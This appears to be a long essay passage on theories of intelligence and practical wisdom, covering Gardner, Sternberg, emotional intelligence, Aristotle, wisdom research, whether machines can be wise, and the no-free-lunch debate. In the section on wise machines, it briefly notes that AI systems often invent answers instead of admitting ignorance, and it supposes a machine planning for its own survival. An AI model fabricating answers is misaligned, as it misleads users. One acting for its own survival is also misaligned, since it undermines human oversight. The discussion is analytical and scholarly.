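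White objects instead that Gardner has no reason to stop at seven or eight intelligences. If acting intelligently means adapting flexibly in pursuit of a goal, White argues, there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are kinds of goal. He cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's remark that "the boxer, the surgeon, the poet and the salesman" each apply their own standards to their own tasks. Gardner concedes that a list of dozens of sub-intelligences might be more accurate, but he keeps the list short because teachers could not use a long one. That is a sensible reason for a school, but it means that the number of intelligences is partly a matter of convenience.

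### Sternberg's practical intelligence

Robert Sternberg, the psychologist who made practical intelligence a subject of research, divides intelligence into three kinds according to what people use it for. People use analytical intelligence to compare, judge and solve set problems, creative intelligence to cope with new situations and produce ideas, and practical intelligence to make their abilities work in ordinary life. He used to illustrate the three kinds by describing three graduate students. "Alice" had superb test scores but few ideas of her own, while "Barbara" had poor scores and excellent ideas. "Celia" was outstanding in neither respect, but she worked out what employers wanted and got the job offers.

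Hedlund and colleagues define practical intelligence as the ability to find the best fit between oneself and one's surroundings, in pursuit of goals one values. People can do this by adapting to their surroundings, changing them or choosing new ones. The mathematician who inherited the furniture shop could have learned the trade, turned the shop into a business that suited her, or sold it.

This definition gives Sternberg his own reply to the charge of renaming talents. He can argue that a musical gift helps mainly with music, but everyone has to fit into some surroundings, so practical intelligence is no more a special talent than reasoning is. Gardner disagrees and left common sense off his list of intelligences, after considering it, because he thought good intuition about people predicts little about intuition with machines. He also objects that Sternberg expects the same mental processes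 to work on words, pictures and people alike. Researchers could test this disagreement between the two critics of IQ by checking whether people who quickly learn how things work in one job also do so in a very different one.

Sternberg's tests concentrate on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience without being taught. Hedlund and colleagues give the example of an army company commander whose superior interfered in everything. One fellow commander constantly took routine matters to this superior and lost his command after twelve months. Another looked for chances to brief him and had to answer many questions about details. The commander in the example learned to solve problems himself and went to the superior only twice, once about a lieutenant's marriage and once about a gang among the soldiers. He would not have found this approach in a manual, and a different superior might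 have wanted daily visits.

To build a test, researchers collect incidents like this one, in which people learned something important about their job that they had not learned in school or from a manual. They turn each incident into a short description with several possible responses. In one example, a manager has to deal with a quarrel between two subordinates. The person taking the test rates how good each response would be, and the researchers compare these ratings with those of experts. They often square each difference and add up the results, so a lower total is better. The ratings in the following table, which use a scale from 1 to 9, are invented, and so is the last response.

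| Response | Experts' average | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet each of them separately to hear both sides | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Bring them together to air their grievances | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Wait for the quarrel to blow over | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total of squared differences | | 17 | 5 |

Ben scores higher than Ann, although he prefers the joint meeting and she ranks all three responses in the same order as the experts. She loses points because she rates everything highly. Testers can avoid this by adjusting for how each person uses the scale, or by asking only for the best and worst responses.

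Deciding who the experts are is harder. Long service is a poor guide, because in two studies reported by Hedlund and colleagues, one of managers and one of military leaders, people who had spent more years in a job or organisation scored lower. Rank is a better guide, because people at higher levels generally score higher. But using senior people as the standard assumes that organisations promote those who do the job well, and some may mainly promote those who are good at getting promoted. One scenario in an early test by Richard Wagner and Sternberg is even about what a manager should do to rise quickly to the top of the company. Whether such scores predict performance beyond what general ability predicts is a separate and much disputed question.

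### Emotional intelligence as an ability

In 1990 the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed that reasoning about emotions is an ability on which people differ, as they do in reasoning about numbers. Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller *Emotional Intelligence* made the term famous but stretched it to cover zeal, persistence and other traits of character. Mayer and Salovey kept to four abilities:

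- perceiving emotions, in faces and voices for instance;
- using emotions to help thinking, as when someone checks a contract for mistakes while in a cautious mood;
- understanding emotions, including how one turns into another;
- managing emotions, one's own and other people's.

They also set three standards for calling this an intelligence. It had to consist of abilities that testers can measure by performance, correlate moderately with the abilities that psychologists already recognised, and grow with age and experience. Gardner, by contrast, hoped for as little correlation with ordinary intelligence as possible. Mayer and Salovey's theory is compatible with *g*. In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues tested 688 students and found that emotional intelligence could be placed beside fluid reasoning and the other broad abilities in the CHC model, with a loading of 0.80 on *g*. A model without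 *g*, in which the abilities were only correlated, also fitted the scores.

Mayer and Salovey's tests use problems because asking people how well they understand feelings would measure their opinion of themselves. In one problem, a man is already anxious about his workload when his supervisor brings him another project, and the test-taker chooses whether he will feel overwhelmed, depressed, ashamed, self-conscious or jittery. Most readers will choose "overwhelmed", but scoring the test requires some way to establish that this answer is right.

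The best-known test of emotional intelligence, which Mayer, Salovey and David Caruso published in 2002, offers two ways to score answers. Under consensus scoring, an answer earns the proportion of a large sample that chose it, so if 60 percent chose "overwhelmed", that answer earns 0.60. Expert scoring works the same way, but the sample is 21 researchers who study emotion. The two methods give people nearly the same scores. This could mean that the public is collectively good at judging emotions, or that the researchers share the public's conventional views.

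Under consensus scoring, the most common answer always earns the most credit, so most people can't be wrong, as they can be on a hard arithmetic question. Suppose a photograph shows a woman smiling politely to hide her contempt, and one viewer in twenty notices. The nineteen who see happiness each earn 0.95, and the one who sees contempt earns 0.05. A test scored this way can identify people who are bad at reading emotions but not those who are exceptionally good at it.

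Other methods avoid this problem for some questions. A tester can ask the woman in the photograph what she felt. For questions about understanding emotions, MacCann and Richard Roberts wrote a test in 2008 that takes its answers from a theory of what causes each emotion, so the score is only as good as the theory. For example, relief is the right answer when something unwelcome stops. Managing emotions is the hardest to score, because the best way to calm a friend depends on the friend. Also, someone who knows the best response may still lose their temper in a real situation.

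### Knowing how

Philosophers have long discussed that gap between knowing the right answer and acting well. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first thinking of a correct rule and then applying it. A person can also be intelligent or stupid in choosing a rule to suit the situation. If choosing intelligently required another rule, choosing that rule would require yet another, and nobody would ever begin to act. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain statements are true. For example, a witty person can make good jokes without being able to give a recipe for them.

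Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that a cyclist does know a truth, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride a bicycle. People can use such knowledge without first consulting it, just as they turn a door handle without reciting how handles work, so Ryle's regress does not arise. But Stanley and Williamson add that the cyclist must grasp this truth in a practical way, which reading it in a book would not provide. Both sides therefore agree that someone can know all the right sentences and still be unable to ride, and this is the point that matters most for testing.

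"We can know more than we can tell," the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). One of his examples there is that we can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. He also described the rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip has to steer into a curve, and for a given tilt the sharpness of the curve must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the rider has to turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help them.

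Hedlund and colleagues name Polanyi as one source of their idea of tacit knowledge. Tests that use written statements can reach some knowledge that people can't put into words, because people can sometimes recognise what they can't describe. A witness who can't describe a face may still pick out the right photograph, and a manager who couldn't explain how to settle a quarrel may still recognise a good suggestion. But the tests can't show whether the manager would handle the quarrel well.

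### Dreyfus's argument

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this view of skill into an argument against artificial intelligence, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and later books. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Skilled people usually respond to a situation directly, without applying rules to a list of facts.
2. To respond well, they need a background sense of what matters, and nobody could write all of it down.
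3. People get this background by living among others with a human body and human needs, and there is no other way to get it.
4. A computer has no such life, and it can work only with facts and rules that programmers have made explicit.
5. Therefore no computer will have ordinary human understanding.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart supported the first premise with an experiment on a chess master, Julio Kaplan. They had Kaplan add numbers that he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the adding must have left him little capacity for working out moves. The experiment tested only one player, but the premise is plausible for familiar situations. Dreyfus accepted that experts stop to deliberate when something unusual happens.

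The part of the fourth premise about explicit rules was true of most AI programs in 1972. In 1983 Gardner could still write that a child of four or five far outperformed any computer program for language, and that even the best linguists had not managed to write down the rules of children's speech. Language models avoided this problem by learning grammar from predicting text, so nobody had to write the rules. Dreyfus had already granted in the 1992 edition of his book that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, escape his objection to explicit rules. He then relied on the third premise, arguing that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and bodies.

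Today's AI systems challenge that third premise the most. Language models have no bodies, yet they have learned much of the background from text, as GPT-5's high score for general knowledge from Hendrycks and colleagues suggests. The sociologist Harry Collins had already challenged the premise in the 1990s by pointing to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had been blind from birth and had never used her hands. She had learned about the world largely from books that others read to her, and she talked about it fluently. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and felt hunger and pain, but that reply does not apply to language models.

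A defender of Dreyfus can say that the models get their background from text written by people with bodies. That is true, but it abandons his conclusion, because it means a machine can get the background without living a human life. His premise that know-how requires a body is easier to defend for physical skills, since even a robot that learns to walk by falling over learns with a body. Experiments are needed to test how well the models use their background when they deal with people.

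Gardner reached a conclusion like Dreyfus's by a different argument. In 2004 he called it a "category error" to think that computers could develop the personal intelligences, because having a conception of persons requires belonging to a community with certain values. He added that in some years humans and computers might chuckle at his ignorance. No test result could refute his argument, because it treats belonging to a community as part of what understanding people means. For the same reason, it gives no grounds to expect that a computer would be bad at predicting what people feel or choosing what to say to them.

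## Practical wisdom as distinct from cleverness

A confidence trickster who lives off other people's savings has to read faces, calm a victim's suspicious daughter and know which banks ask awkward questions, none of which is taught in school. Gardner would see interpersonal intelligence in these skills, and Sternberg tacit knowledge. Yet most people would hesitate to say that the trickster has good judgement, because they also care what the judgement is used for.

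In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle defined practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as a reasoned and true capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. People who have it deliberate well about the good life as a whole, not just about their health or strength. His example of such a person was the Athenian statesman Pericles.

### Science, craft and experience

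Scientific knowledge, in Aristotle's strict sense, concerns things that can't be otherwise, such as the sum of a triangle's angles, and a teacher can pass it on by proof. People deliberate only about things they can change, such as whether to forgive a debt, and they can't settle such questions by proof.

Crafts such as building also deal with things people can change, but a craft aims at a product. A builder works to produce a house, and can let others decide whether the town needs one. In action, acting well is itself the aim. Aristotle adds that someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better at a craft than someone who makes it by accident. A good pianist, for instance, can play wrong notes for a comedy. With practical wisdom, the deliberate mistake is worse. A man who humiliates his friend on purpose shows worse judgement than one who does it through clumsiness.

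General knowledge isn't enough to act well. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will help a patient less than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Similarly, the mathematician with the furniture shop could probably have explained why firms should keep experienced staff, but she didn't notice that her workshop manager was about to leave.

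This is also why, according to Aristotle, there are young geometers but no young people with practical wisdom. Mathematics deals in abstractions, which a gifted teenager can master, but understanding particular people and situations takes years of experience. For the same reason, he suggests, a boy can become a mathematician but not a philosopher or a physicist. The first principles of those subjects come from experience, and the young can only state them without conviction. He advises paying as much attention to the unproved opinions of experienced people as to proofs, because experience has taught them to see what matters. He thought that great learning could not replace practical wisdom, and that philosophers like Thales and Anaxagoras knew things that were "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine, but useless", since they did not seek what is good for human beings.

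### The swindler and the kind neighbour

Suppose a retired teacher asks two people what to do with her savings, and both give advice that would lose her the money. One, a swindler, persuades her to invest in a company that doesn't exist. The other, a kind neighbour, urges her to put everything into his cousin's restaurant because he believes in the cousin and wants them both to be happy.

The swindler has what Aristotle calls cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. A wise person needs cleverness too, because good goals are of little use to someone who can't achieve them. The neighbour has only what Aristotle calls natural virtue, a good disposition without the insight to guide it. Aristotle compares this to a strong body that moves without sight and falls harder because of its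 strength.

Aristotle argues that a person must be good to judge correctly what to do, so practical wisdom is more than cleverness with good aims added. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and he thinks that wickedness distorts people's view of what is best. The swindler reasons flawlessly, but from the false premise that money matters more than the teacher's security. The swindler is therefore mistaken as well as harmful, and Aristotle concludes that "it is impossible to be practically wise without being good".

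This conclusion depends on whether there is anything for the swindler to be mistaken about. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that reason can find the means to an end but can't show that one final end is better than another. On his view, the swindler may see the teacher's distress clearly and not care, in which case no further insight would help. Aristotle is more convincing about the ordinary effects of bad habits. Someone who lies to everybody may well come to believe that everybody lies, and so misjudge an honest partner. But not every bad person need misjudge people in this way, and an observant swindler could understand the victims well enough to write a perceptive novel about them.

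The theory is also circular, because full virtue requires practical wisdom and practical wisdom requires virtue. The usual solution, which draws on an earlier part of the *Ethics*, is that children get used to acting well under guidance before they understand why, and virtue and practical wisdom then develop together.

### The Berlin wisdom paradigm

In the 1980s Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began to test people for wisdom. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, define it as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. They give people a short problem about an invented person and record them thinking aloud. In one problem, a good friend telephones to say that he or she can't go on and has decided to commit suicide. In another, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Trained judges then rate each answer on a seven-point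 scale for five qualities:

- factual knowledge about life, such as how much people change between 15 and 25;
- procedural knowledge, such as how to disagree with the girl without driving her away;
- lifespan contextualism, which means considering her family, schooling and culture, and her past and future;
- relativism of values, which means tolerance for people with other priorities, though not the view that anything goes;
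- recognition and management of uncertainty, such as having a plan in case the advice turns out to be wrong.

A low-rated answer in the article rejects a 15-year-old girl's marriage as a crazy idea. A high-rated answer agrees that marrying at that age is usually a mistake, but asks whether the girl is dying, has lost her parents or lives in another culture, and how she is feeling. A sceptic might reply that the blunt answer is probably right, and that people score well for saying "it depends". The judges do rate the quality of the thinking rather than the decision, so a person could score well and still give the girl bad advice.

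Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it scores above 5 or so on every criterion. An answer rated 7, 7, 7, 7 and 4 would fail, though its average is 6.4, while one rated 5.5 throughout would pass. Few people do so well. Clinical psychologists, who deal with such problems for a living, averaged 3.8, which was better than other professionals but close to the middle of the scale. Psychologists wrote the test, which might have given the clinicians an unfair advantage, so Baltes and Staudinger also tested 21 people from other fields whom a panel of non-psychologists had nominated as wise. The nominees did at least as well as the psychologists overall, and better on the problem of the suicidal friend.

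In four studies with 533 people aged 20 to 89, average scores did not rise between about 25 and 75. Most of the growth seems to come between 15 and 25. This supports Aristotle's belief that the young lack something adults have, but not his belief that further decades of experience add to it. However, the studies compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so differences between generations may have hidden some growth.

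Baltes and Staudinger also compared wisdom scores with 33 measures of intelligence, personality, creativity and thinking style. The ten most useful measures together accounted for 40 percent of the variation in wisdom scores. Only 2 percent was unique to intelligence tests, but intelligence may matter more than that suggests, because the figure excludes whatever it shares with creativity and the other measures. Performance on other wisdom problems accounted for a further 19 percent, which they take as a sign that wisdom is more than the sum of the 33 measures. Some of that 19 percent may come from the test format, since a person who talks well about one invented stranger will probably talk well about another.

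The swindler could do very well on this test, because con artists need to know how people behave under pressure, how values differ between families, and what to do when a plan goes wrong. None of the five criteria concerns what the speaker wants. Baltes and Staudinger saw this problem and insisted that wisdom serves the good of oneself and others. They explained that they had assumed this in nearly all their criteria, and they considered making it explicit.

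Aristotle would probably also have objected that this shows "understanding", his term for sound judgement about matters that other people raise, rather than practical wisdom. Understanding is limited to judging, whereas practical wisdom directs what a person does. People who discuss an invented friend's despair may show understanding, but they don't have to act on it, for instance by staying on the telephone with the friend.

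### Sternberg's balance theory and the common model

Sternberg's 1998 definition, which Evidence-Based Wisdom's *The Balance Theory of Wisdom* (2015) reproduces, describes wisdom as the use of tacit knowledge, guided by values, to achieve a common good. Wise people balance their own interests against those of other people and of larger bodies such as a town or a country. They also adapt to, change or leave their surroundings, as practically intelligent people do. Sternberg distinguishes wisdom from practical intelligence by its aims, because a practically intelligent person may be entirely selfish.

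A practically intelligent heir might have sold the furniture shop to a property developer at the top of the market. A wise one, on Sternberg's account, would also have considered the workshop manager, the relatives and the customers, and where the sale would leave each of them in ten years. The theory doesn't specify how much weight she should give their interests. Sternberg and Glück add in *Wisdom* that she should use positive ethical values, but two sincere people with such values could still disagree about whether to sell.

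Sternberg was once a kind but inept adviser himself. In a 2026 symposium by Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari, he recalls telling one of his first graduate students to take the most prestigious job on offer instead of the one that fitted best. The student did so and ended up a misfit. Sternberg, then in his late twenties, says he didn't realize how little he knew.

Sternberg is also sceptical of hypothetical problems, because he has seen too many leaders say wise things in tests and classes and then use power for themselves. *Balance Theory of Wisdom* attributes such failures to foolishness, including the belief that one knows everything or can't be caught, rather than to low intelligence. This is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to compare failed leaders with equally intelligent ones who succeeded.

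Michel Ferrari doubts that anyone can measure wisdom the way they measure the circumference of the Earth. While interviewing a 90-year-old man for a study, he asked about a time when the man had been wise. The man described slipping as he boarded a bus and breaking his hip. He said the fall itself wasn't wise, but it had changed his life in an instant, and it was wise to realise that any moment could do so. Ferrari still considers this the wisest answer in the study, though a judge with a list of criteria might have marked it as failing to answer the question.

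In 2020 Igor Grossmann and other wisdom researchers tried to state what their theories had in common. Their common wisdom model has two parts. The first is moral grounding, which includes seeking the truth, balancing interests and caring about the common good. The second is sound metacognition, or good management of one's own thinking. People with sound metacognition look at a problem from several perspectives, consider its context and know the limits of their knowledge. The swindler may have excellent metacognition but lacks moral grounding. The neighbour cares about the teacher's good but doesn't consider what he doesn't know about restaurants.

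### Is it one trait?

Practical wisdom may be several qualities under one name. Philosophers use it to explain how people notice what matters in a situation, set good aims, find the means to them and settle conflicts between virtues. In *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* (2021), the philosopher Christian Miller asked why one trait should do all of this when several separate capacities might. The moral virtues may already do some of it, since a compassionate person notices suffering without help from a further trait. The psychologist Daniel Lapsley doubted that practical wisdom is a plausible psychological trait at all. Developmental psychologists already study self-control, metacognition and moral identity, which may leave nothing for practical wisdom to explain.

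The philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson and his colleagues list four functions of practical wisdom: picking out the morally important features of a situation, weighing virtues when they conflict, drawing on a general picture of a good life, and bringing emotions into line with reason. They argue that something has to coordinate these functions. For example, a nurse may have to decide how much to tell a frightened patient when the honest answer differs from the kind one, and neither virtue is enough to settle the choice. In 2022 Kristjánsson's group measured the functions with existing tests and found that a model with a single overall factor fitted the scores.

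That factor doesn't refute Miller, just as *g* doesn't refute Thomson, because separate capacities that overlap can also produce a general factor. The nurse example is a better argument, though Miller could say that she relies on the same general ability to weigh reasons that she uses to choose a flat. To settle this, researchers would need to know whether people who judge well in one part of life also judge well in others.

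Sternberg thinks people who are wise in one part of life often aren't wise in another. He and his colleagues say people may be wise at home and foolish at work, and he knows of no general factor of wisdom comparable to *g*. He attributes this to tacit knowledge, which differs from one field to another. The Berlin group's five criteria do correlate, at between 0.50 and 0.77, but these are ratings of the same answers, and a judge who likes an answer may rate it higher on every criterion.

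Wisdom scores also depend on circumstances. Baltes and Staudinger report that people scored almost a standard deviation higher, equivalent to about 15 IQ points, if they first discussed the problem with someone close to them and had time to think it over. Imagining such a conversation also helped. Wisdom could still be a trait if everyone improved by a similar amount, but the result suggests that a single test that people take alone underestimates how wisely most of them could act.

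Miller and Lapsley are probably right that nobody has shown practical wisdom to be one psychological capacity. Aristotle's distinction doesn't depend on wisdom being a single capacity, because the swindler and the neighbour would still fail in different ways if it turned out to be several.

### What machines lack now and what they could never have

People who deny that machines are wise may mean that no present machine is wise or that no machine could be. Tests of present systems can support or refute the first claim. The second requires an argument that wisdom needs something no machine could have.

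The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), made mainly the first claim. He called the calculation that AI systems do "reckoning", and accepted that they might do it far better than people. For Smith, judgement is careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. It requires accepting that one's picture of the world must fit the world, and caring when it doesn't. If a navigation program directs a car into a lake, a driver with judgement stops at the water because she cares about getting home safely, not about following the map. Smith saw no sign that the methods of the time were leading to judgement, but he did not say that a machine could never have it.

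In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor compares today's AI systems to mirrors. They reflect patterns in what people have already said and done, and even an accurate reflection is not a second person. Vallor thinks practical wisdom matters most when old habits no longer fit new circumstances, which is when a reflection of the past helps least. She also worries about the people who use these systems, because if practical wisdom grows through practice, those who leave their decisions to machines will develop less of it.

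The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves the future open, but it also sees inherent limits in any system that works by calculation and has no body. In its view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person and develops through a life with others. People can gain wisdom from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and no device that works solely with data can match such experiences. The Vatican has a moral reason for insisting on this difference, since it fears that if people equate intelligence with performing tasks, they will value one another by the work they can do.

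Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) repeats that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not mature through relationships. It says they adapt statistically to data, which can be very effective but "does not imply inner growth". It also warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. That warning applies to claims about what machines can do now, but an argument about what a machine is would not go out of date in the same way.

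The argument from experience could mean that illness and reconciliation matter because of what people learn from them. A machine might then learn some of the same lessons from written accounts, and researchers could test how much. Alternatively, having lived through such events could be part of what "wisdom" means. In that case a machine would not be wise whatever its test results, though bereaved people might still reasonably want its advice if that advice was excellent.

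Confucian philosophers have a related dispute about compassion. In the fourth century BC, Mencius argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, with no thought of reward. City News Service's *Who Defines Reality* reports that in September 2026 Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University, proposed a "Mencian test" for AI. Bai asks whether an AI system that recognised someone's suffering and produced the perfect compassionate response would demonstrate moral intelligence or only simulate it convincingly.

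A good swindler would also pass the test, at least for an afternoon, since the teacher handed over her savings because she felt cared for. A longer test could create situations where showing compassion puts the system at a disadvantage, and check whether it still does so. This would give some evidence about the system's aims, but not about whether it feels anything.

Bai also points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, never decided that Go was worth playing. It was given its goal, but people are given many of theirs too. Mencius thought people were born with the beginnings of compassion, and Aristotle thought they acquired good aims from their upbringing. So we can't deny that machines have practical wisdom just because their goals were given to them.

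Chenyang Li (2026), in *Uma diferença fundamental entre seres humanos virtuosos e sistemas de IA robótica*, instead argues that a robot's virtues serve the specific purposes for which people designed it, whereas human beings also aim at a good life as a whole. A care robot might be patient because its job requires patience, but a patient nurse is also trying to live well after her shift. This distinction is close to Aristotle's definition of practical wisdom. It is less convincing for general-purpose AI systems than for care robots, although even a very general system may have no life of its own to plan. Aristotle mentions that people credit some animals with practical wisdom because they show foresight about their own lives. A machine that planned for its own survival would meet that loose standard, but this is not what people who want wise machines mean by wisdom.

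Some researchers think that machines could acquire good judgement if people built or trained them differently. *聪明的AI，会像司马光一样“砸缸”吗？* (赵宇彤, 2026) reports a discussion of the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child from drowning in it. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at Renmin University, said that the boy acted from a moral intuition based on his own experience of water and breakable things, and that training on data doesn't produce such an intuition. Zeng's team is instead trying to let AI systems gather experience in an environment, learn to put themselves in another's place, and develop something like moral intuition.

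In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Grossmann and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argue that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, such as when the values at stake have no common scale or nobody can list the possible outcomes. People then rely on rules of thumb, such as "trust your own judgement" and "trust the expert", which often conflict. Metacognition helps them choose between these rules. In one example, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague because she realises he or she knows more about the patient's history.

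Johnson and colleagues think AI systems are especially weak at this, since they often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance. They suggest training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for humility and then to act on it. To test the model, they would give it new, detailed social dilemmas and have people rate its reasoning as well as its answers. They admit that no such test can replace experience of how a system behaves in the world, so they want systems to be introduced slowly.

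Johnson and colleagues' proposal covers the metacognitive half of the common wisdom model much better than the moral half. They would rather give machines good strategies for reasoning than the "right" values, because people disagree about values and may later change their minds. But a swindler is more dangerous if she knows the limits of her knowledge and sees things from her victim's perspective. They point out that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and suggest that wise machines might too. The evidence for that tendency comes from studies of humans, most of whom grew up among people who taught them to care about others. A machine could learn the metacognition without the concern for others, and Johnson and colleagues list the possible misuse of wise AI among their open questions.

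## The view that no single scale of intelligence exists

A desert ant looking for food may zigzag for a hundred metres across bare ground and then run straight home to a nest hole it can't see. It does this by keeping a running total of the distances and directions it has walked. An ant that is 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its nest runs 50 metres back along the diagonal. If a researcher moves it just before it starts for home, it runs the same 50 metres in the same direction and misses the nest.

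Some researchers think all intelligence is a good fit between one kind of agent and one kind of setting. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls them pluralists and their opponents realists. Each side makes three claims.

| | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | one universal process, which brains and machines carry out more or less well | many processes with no common measure |
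| How to study it | look for principles that hold everywhere | study each process in the setting where it developed |
| Whether to rank agents | yes, by how close they come to the universal process | no, because rankings across different systems are impossible or meaningless |

These are the ends of a spectrum. A researcher might believe in one universal process but still test each ability separately, because nobody yet has a good universal test.

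The ant's method suits open desert but would work badly in a forest, where remembering landmarks works better. Pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that outsiders impose the description "path planning" on ants, which merely follow chemical gradients that happened to work. That answer doesn't fit Oldenburg and colleagues' own account, in which the ant adds up distances and directions. An animal that does this is working out where its nest is, as a hiker with a compass can.

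The realists therefore have the stronger argument about the problem, but it doesn't establish a ranking. A biologist can time an ant and a hiker finding their way home, first across a desert and then through a forest. If each wins once, ranking them overall requires deciding how much each setting counts, and nothing about the ant or the hiker determines that. Pluralism is hardest to argue against in this modest form, which allows comparisons on a single task but denies that there is a correct way to combine them.

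GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so it comes out ahead whatever weights the domains are given. Weights also matter little when abilities correlate strongly, which is why very different test batteries rank people in much the same order. But weights can decide a comparison between GPT-5 and a ten-year-old, because each can do things the other can't, such as calculus for GPT-5 and remembering what happened yesterday for the child.

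Oldenburg and colleagues admit that if any way of coping that works is intelligent, as full pluralism holds, then every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A crow that bends a wire into a hook would be no more intelligent than a tick that waits on a grass stem for a host. They suggest asking instead how efficient, inventive or dangerous to others an agent is, and making such comparisons only within particular groups. But ranking agents by inventiveness would bring back much of what people meant by intelligence.

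As a compromise, Dhar and colleagues would measure breadth of performance instead of intelligence. To defend this, they imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for good average results across all three sports. The second prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports. The first engineer can succeed without believing in that hidden trait. But the average still depends on how much weight each sport gets.

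### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are under the illusion that their own intelligence is general. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because human memory is too small to search through enough of the possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

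Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he described the brain as roughly a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can carry out any calculation. He argued that with enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and built 747s.

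Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers now play far better. They also reject the appeal to Turing machines, because people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

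The objection to the Turing machine argument is right, because a home computer from 1982 could also carry out any calculation with unlimited memory and time, and nobody would call it extremely general. Hassabis's point about invention is stronger, because evolution can't have selected anyone for designing airliners. Carlsen's losses to computers don't count against that point, since they show a limit on how well people play chess, not on how many different things people can learn. Much of the disagreement is over the word "general", since both men think people can learn a great deal but not everything.

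### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a forecaster knows only whether Monday and Tuesday were wet or dry, and has to predict Wednesday. Three days can follow eight patterns. The rule "same as yesterday" is right in four of them, and "the opposite of yesterday" in the other four. If all eight patterns are equally likely, no rule can do better, because whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, Wednesday is as likely to be wet as dry.

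Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, averaged over all possible problems, every method of learning from examples is wrong as often as random guessing on cases it hasn't seen. It is wrong half the time if there are two possible answers, and nine times in ten if there are ten.

The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely. On that assumption, as they point out, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow. But real weather comes in spells. If, over three days, the all-wet and all-dry patterns each have a probability of 0.3 and the other six patterns share the remaining 0.4 equally, predicting "same as yesterday" is right 73 percent of the time, while predicting the opposite is right only 27 percent of the time.

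Lattimore and Hutter show that a general method can beat guessing if simpler problems are more likely, though they call their first result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. Their second method, which chooses the simplest rule that fits the examples, also needs good examples. In one illustration, a learner has to sort the sixteen four-digit strings of 0s and 1s by their first digit. If it sees only the eight that begin with 0, it will probably conclude that the answer is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. It will probably find the right rule if it sees a random selection instead.

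Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real problems are simple enough for this to help by measuring how far computers could compress data. Fewer than one in a million random files can be shortened by 21 bits or more, but the real datasets they tried compressed well. They also arranged figures on airline delays and web-page clicks as images and gave them to image-recognition networks, which still fitted the correct answers better than random answers. GPT-3 likewise gave higher probability to simpler number sequences, and so did similar networks before any training.

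This evidence comes from small networks and early language models, but it shows that one learner can do well in many fields if the fields share some structure. So not every field needs its own learner.

Another form of the theorem does support LeCun. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) explains that every learner fails at some tasks where another learner succeeds, regardless of how likely those tasks are, so no learner is universal. But Hassabis had already distinguished universal from general intelligence, and the tasks a learner fails at may be ones that nobody will ever need done.

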